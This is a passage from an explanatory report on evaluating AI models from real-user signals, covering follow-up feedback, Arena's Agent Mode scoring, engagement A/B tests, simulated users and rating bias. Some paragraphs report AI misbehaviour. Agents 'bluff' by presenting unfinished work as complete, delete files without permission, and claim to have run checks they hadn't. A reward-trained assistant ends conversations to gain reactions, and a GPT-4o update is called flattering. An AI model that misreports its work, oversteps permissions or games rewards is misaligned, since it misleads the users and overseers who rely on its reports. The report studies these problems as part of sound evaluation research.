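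For real complaints, the judge preferred the apparently corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are much less reliable than those for planted faults. When people checked which problems the revisions had fixed, they agreed well with the automatic check on planted faults (0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

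Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about half of the real feedback (47.9%) applied to everyone asking the same question. If someone requests a pasta recipe and later asks for a vegan version, the first recipe wasn't necessarily bad. Training a model on that feedback would teach it to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

Their experiment revised answers but didn't train a model on the feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to do that training without a separate judge. The model compares the probabilities it gives to each word of its answer before and after seeing the user's next message. If the user writes that their tap has no washer, "washer" becomes less likely, and training shifts the model's original probabilities the same way. Training on WildChat with this method improved results on standard tests of alignment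 and instruction-following without harming other abilities. Together, these studies suggest that models can learn something useful from follow-up messages, but none of them tested whether users of the trained model got more done.

### How Arena scores long tasks

Arena has moved beyond votes for tasks where comparing two answers is impractical. Its Agent Mode, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates to 4 June 2026, lets a model build a website or research a subject over many steps. Each session gets a randomly chosen model. According to the guide to Agent Mode by Arena (2026), the overall score is an equal average of four signals:

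| Signal | What counts as good |
|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on a task approves the work |
| Praise vs complaint | The user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint |
| Steerability | After a correction, the next response satisfies the user |
| Bash reliability | The model needs few retries after its own computer command fails |

The ranking therefore uses behaviour and completion instead of preference votes, but the first three signals still depend on the user's reaction, and only the fourth comes directly from the computer. The launch version also had a fifth signal, which penalised models for trying to use tools that don't exist.

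On its method page, Arena (2026) calls the calculation causal tracing. For each signal, it estimates how much better a model does than the average model. In simplified form, with $M$ models and an average outcome $\bar{Y}_m$ for model $m$, this is

$$\text{effect of } m = \bar{Y}_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bar{Y}_k$$

If three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks, the average is 60% and their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model is added that completes 80%, the average rises to 65% and the first model's effect falls to +5, although it still completes 70% of its tasks.

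Random assignment keeps expert programmers from all choosing the same model, but it doesn't make every signal fair. Suppose two models each get 100 similar tasks:

- Model A makes mistakes only on 10 hard tasks and fixes 5 after a correction, a success rate of 50%.
- Model B makes mistakes on the same 10 hard tasks and on 30 easy ones. It fixes 5 of the hard ones and 27 of the easy ones, a success rate of 80%.

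B leaves 8 tasks unfixed and A leaves only 5, even though B looks far more steerable. Users correct A only on hard tasks, so the two steerability rates aren't comparable. Bash reliability can have the same problem because it measures only what happens after a mistake.

The choice and weighting of signals also affect the ranking. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall index with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of the next model. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1,346, followed by Fable 5.2 with 1,338. A typical task cost $8.38 with Sonnet and $33.11 with Fable. A buyer who mainly wants finished work might reasonably choose Sonnet despite Fable's overall lead.

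Users can also approve work that isn't finished. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone but present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". In October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index based on 90,000 sessions. It reported that even leading models had deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. A user who believes such a claim may click approve, so task completion measures what users think the agent did.

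### When engagement and benefit diverge

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some of its users the old version of an assistant and others the new one. Both groups use their version over the same period, so rising expectations affect them alike. But the test can show only whether the new version improves whatever the company measures.

Much of what companies can easily measure is engagement, meaning how much and how often people use an assistant. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses the number of words a person writes as a proxy for engagement, and a SPUR score for satisfaction. Engagement can fall even when people benefit more. If a better assistant answers in one message a question that used to take four, people save time but use the assistant less.

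*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an A/B test of an assistant whose users could react to messages with "Love". The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained two new versions of the assistant, giving the reward model's score a moderate weight in one and a large weight in the other. They compared both with the old version, using at least a million prompts for each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the large one. But the version with the large weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because a warm goodbye attracts reactions. The training seemed to change mainly the model's personality, so the extra reactions aren't good evidence that people got better help.

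The conflict between engagement and benefit was clearer with Cheng and colleagues' supportive assistant, which made people more willing to return but less willing to make amends in a dispute. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update also did well in an A/B test. Engagement and benefit can still rise together, since people have good reason to return to an assistant that helps them. A company needs to measure something besides return visits to tell the two cases apart.

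### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Live tests can expose people to worse versions of an assistant, so some researchers simulate users instead. An ordinary assistant simulates users poorly because it tends to be too competent. ChatBench's simulated user had this problem before it was trained on real conversations.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains models to write the user's side of a conversation, using 343,951 English conversations from WildChat. The researchers kept each person's conversations together when dividing the data, so they could test the simulators on people whose messages the models had never seen. But even a simulator that writes just like a confused householder could understand instructions that a real one would get wrong. WildChat also doesn't record whether users solved their problems, such as fixing a dripping tap, so researchers would need a user study to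 find out.

### Who responds, and who sees the data

Even real users can give a distorted picture when some are more likely to respond than others. Suppose two assistants each help 60 out of 100 people fix their taps. One is warm and the other is blunt, which affects who bothers to rate them:

| | Warm assistant | Blunt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Successful users who click thumbs up | 20% of 60 = 12 | 10% of 60 = 6 |
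| Unsuccessful users who click thumbs down | 5% of 40 = 2 | 10% of 40 = 4 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 86% | 60% |

The assistants helped equally often, but the warm one looks much better. Collecting more thumbs ratings wouldn't solve this, and neither would assigning the assistants at random, because the difference arises after people have used them.

Outsiders can rarely check for such problems. Copilot had handled more than five billion conversations by the time of the SPUR study, which used 50,000 of them, or about 0.001%. Microsoft removed personal information and limited access to the authors who worked directly with the data. These precautions are reasonable because people tell assistants about their health, money and relationships, and a model trained on their chats might later reveal details. But the restricted access also prevents other researchers from repeating the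 Copilot results. Public collections are more open but older. Liu and colleagues had to use conversations with models from around 2023 because they lacked logs for newer ones.

### How these signals compare with votes

| Signal | Cost | Coverage | Closeness to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vote | Low, but someone must read two answers | People who choose to vote | Usually a guess made before use |
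| Thumbs rating | Almost nothing | People who choose to click | May come before or after use |
| Follow-up message | Low, but a model must interpret it | People who continue the conversation | Can report what happened when they tried the advice |
| Length of use and return visits | Almost nothing | Every user | Only indirect |
| Errors in an agent's commands | Low | Mostly software tasks | Direct for each command, not for the whole task |

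A clear advantage of votes is that both answers respond to the same request. Everyday signals usually concern a single answer, so a model that gets harder questions will look worse unless the company assigns models at random. With random assignment, the company can use these signals to compare models on long tasks that nobody would want to do twice.

Everyday signals are probably most useful for finding specific faults. A vote against the washer instructions doesn't show what was wrong with them, but the reply "my tap has a cartridge" does. To measure how often an assistant helps, a company could ask a random sample of users the next day whether their problem was solved, which would give them time to see if the advice worked. This would cost more than counting votes, and some people wouldn't reply, but it would include people who had left without giving feedback.
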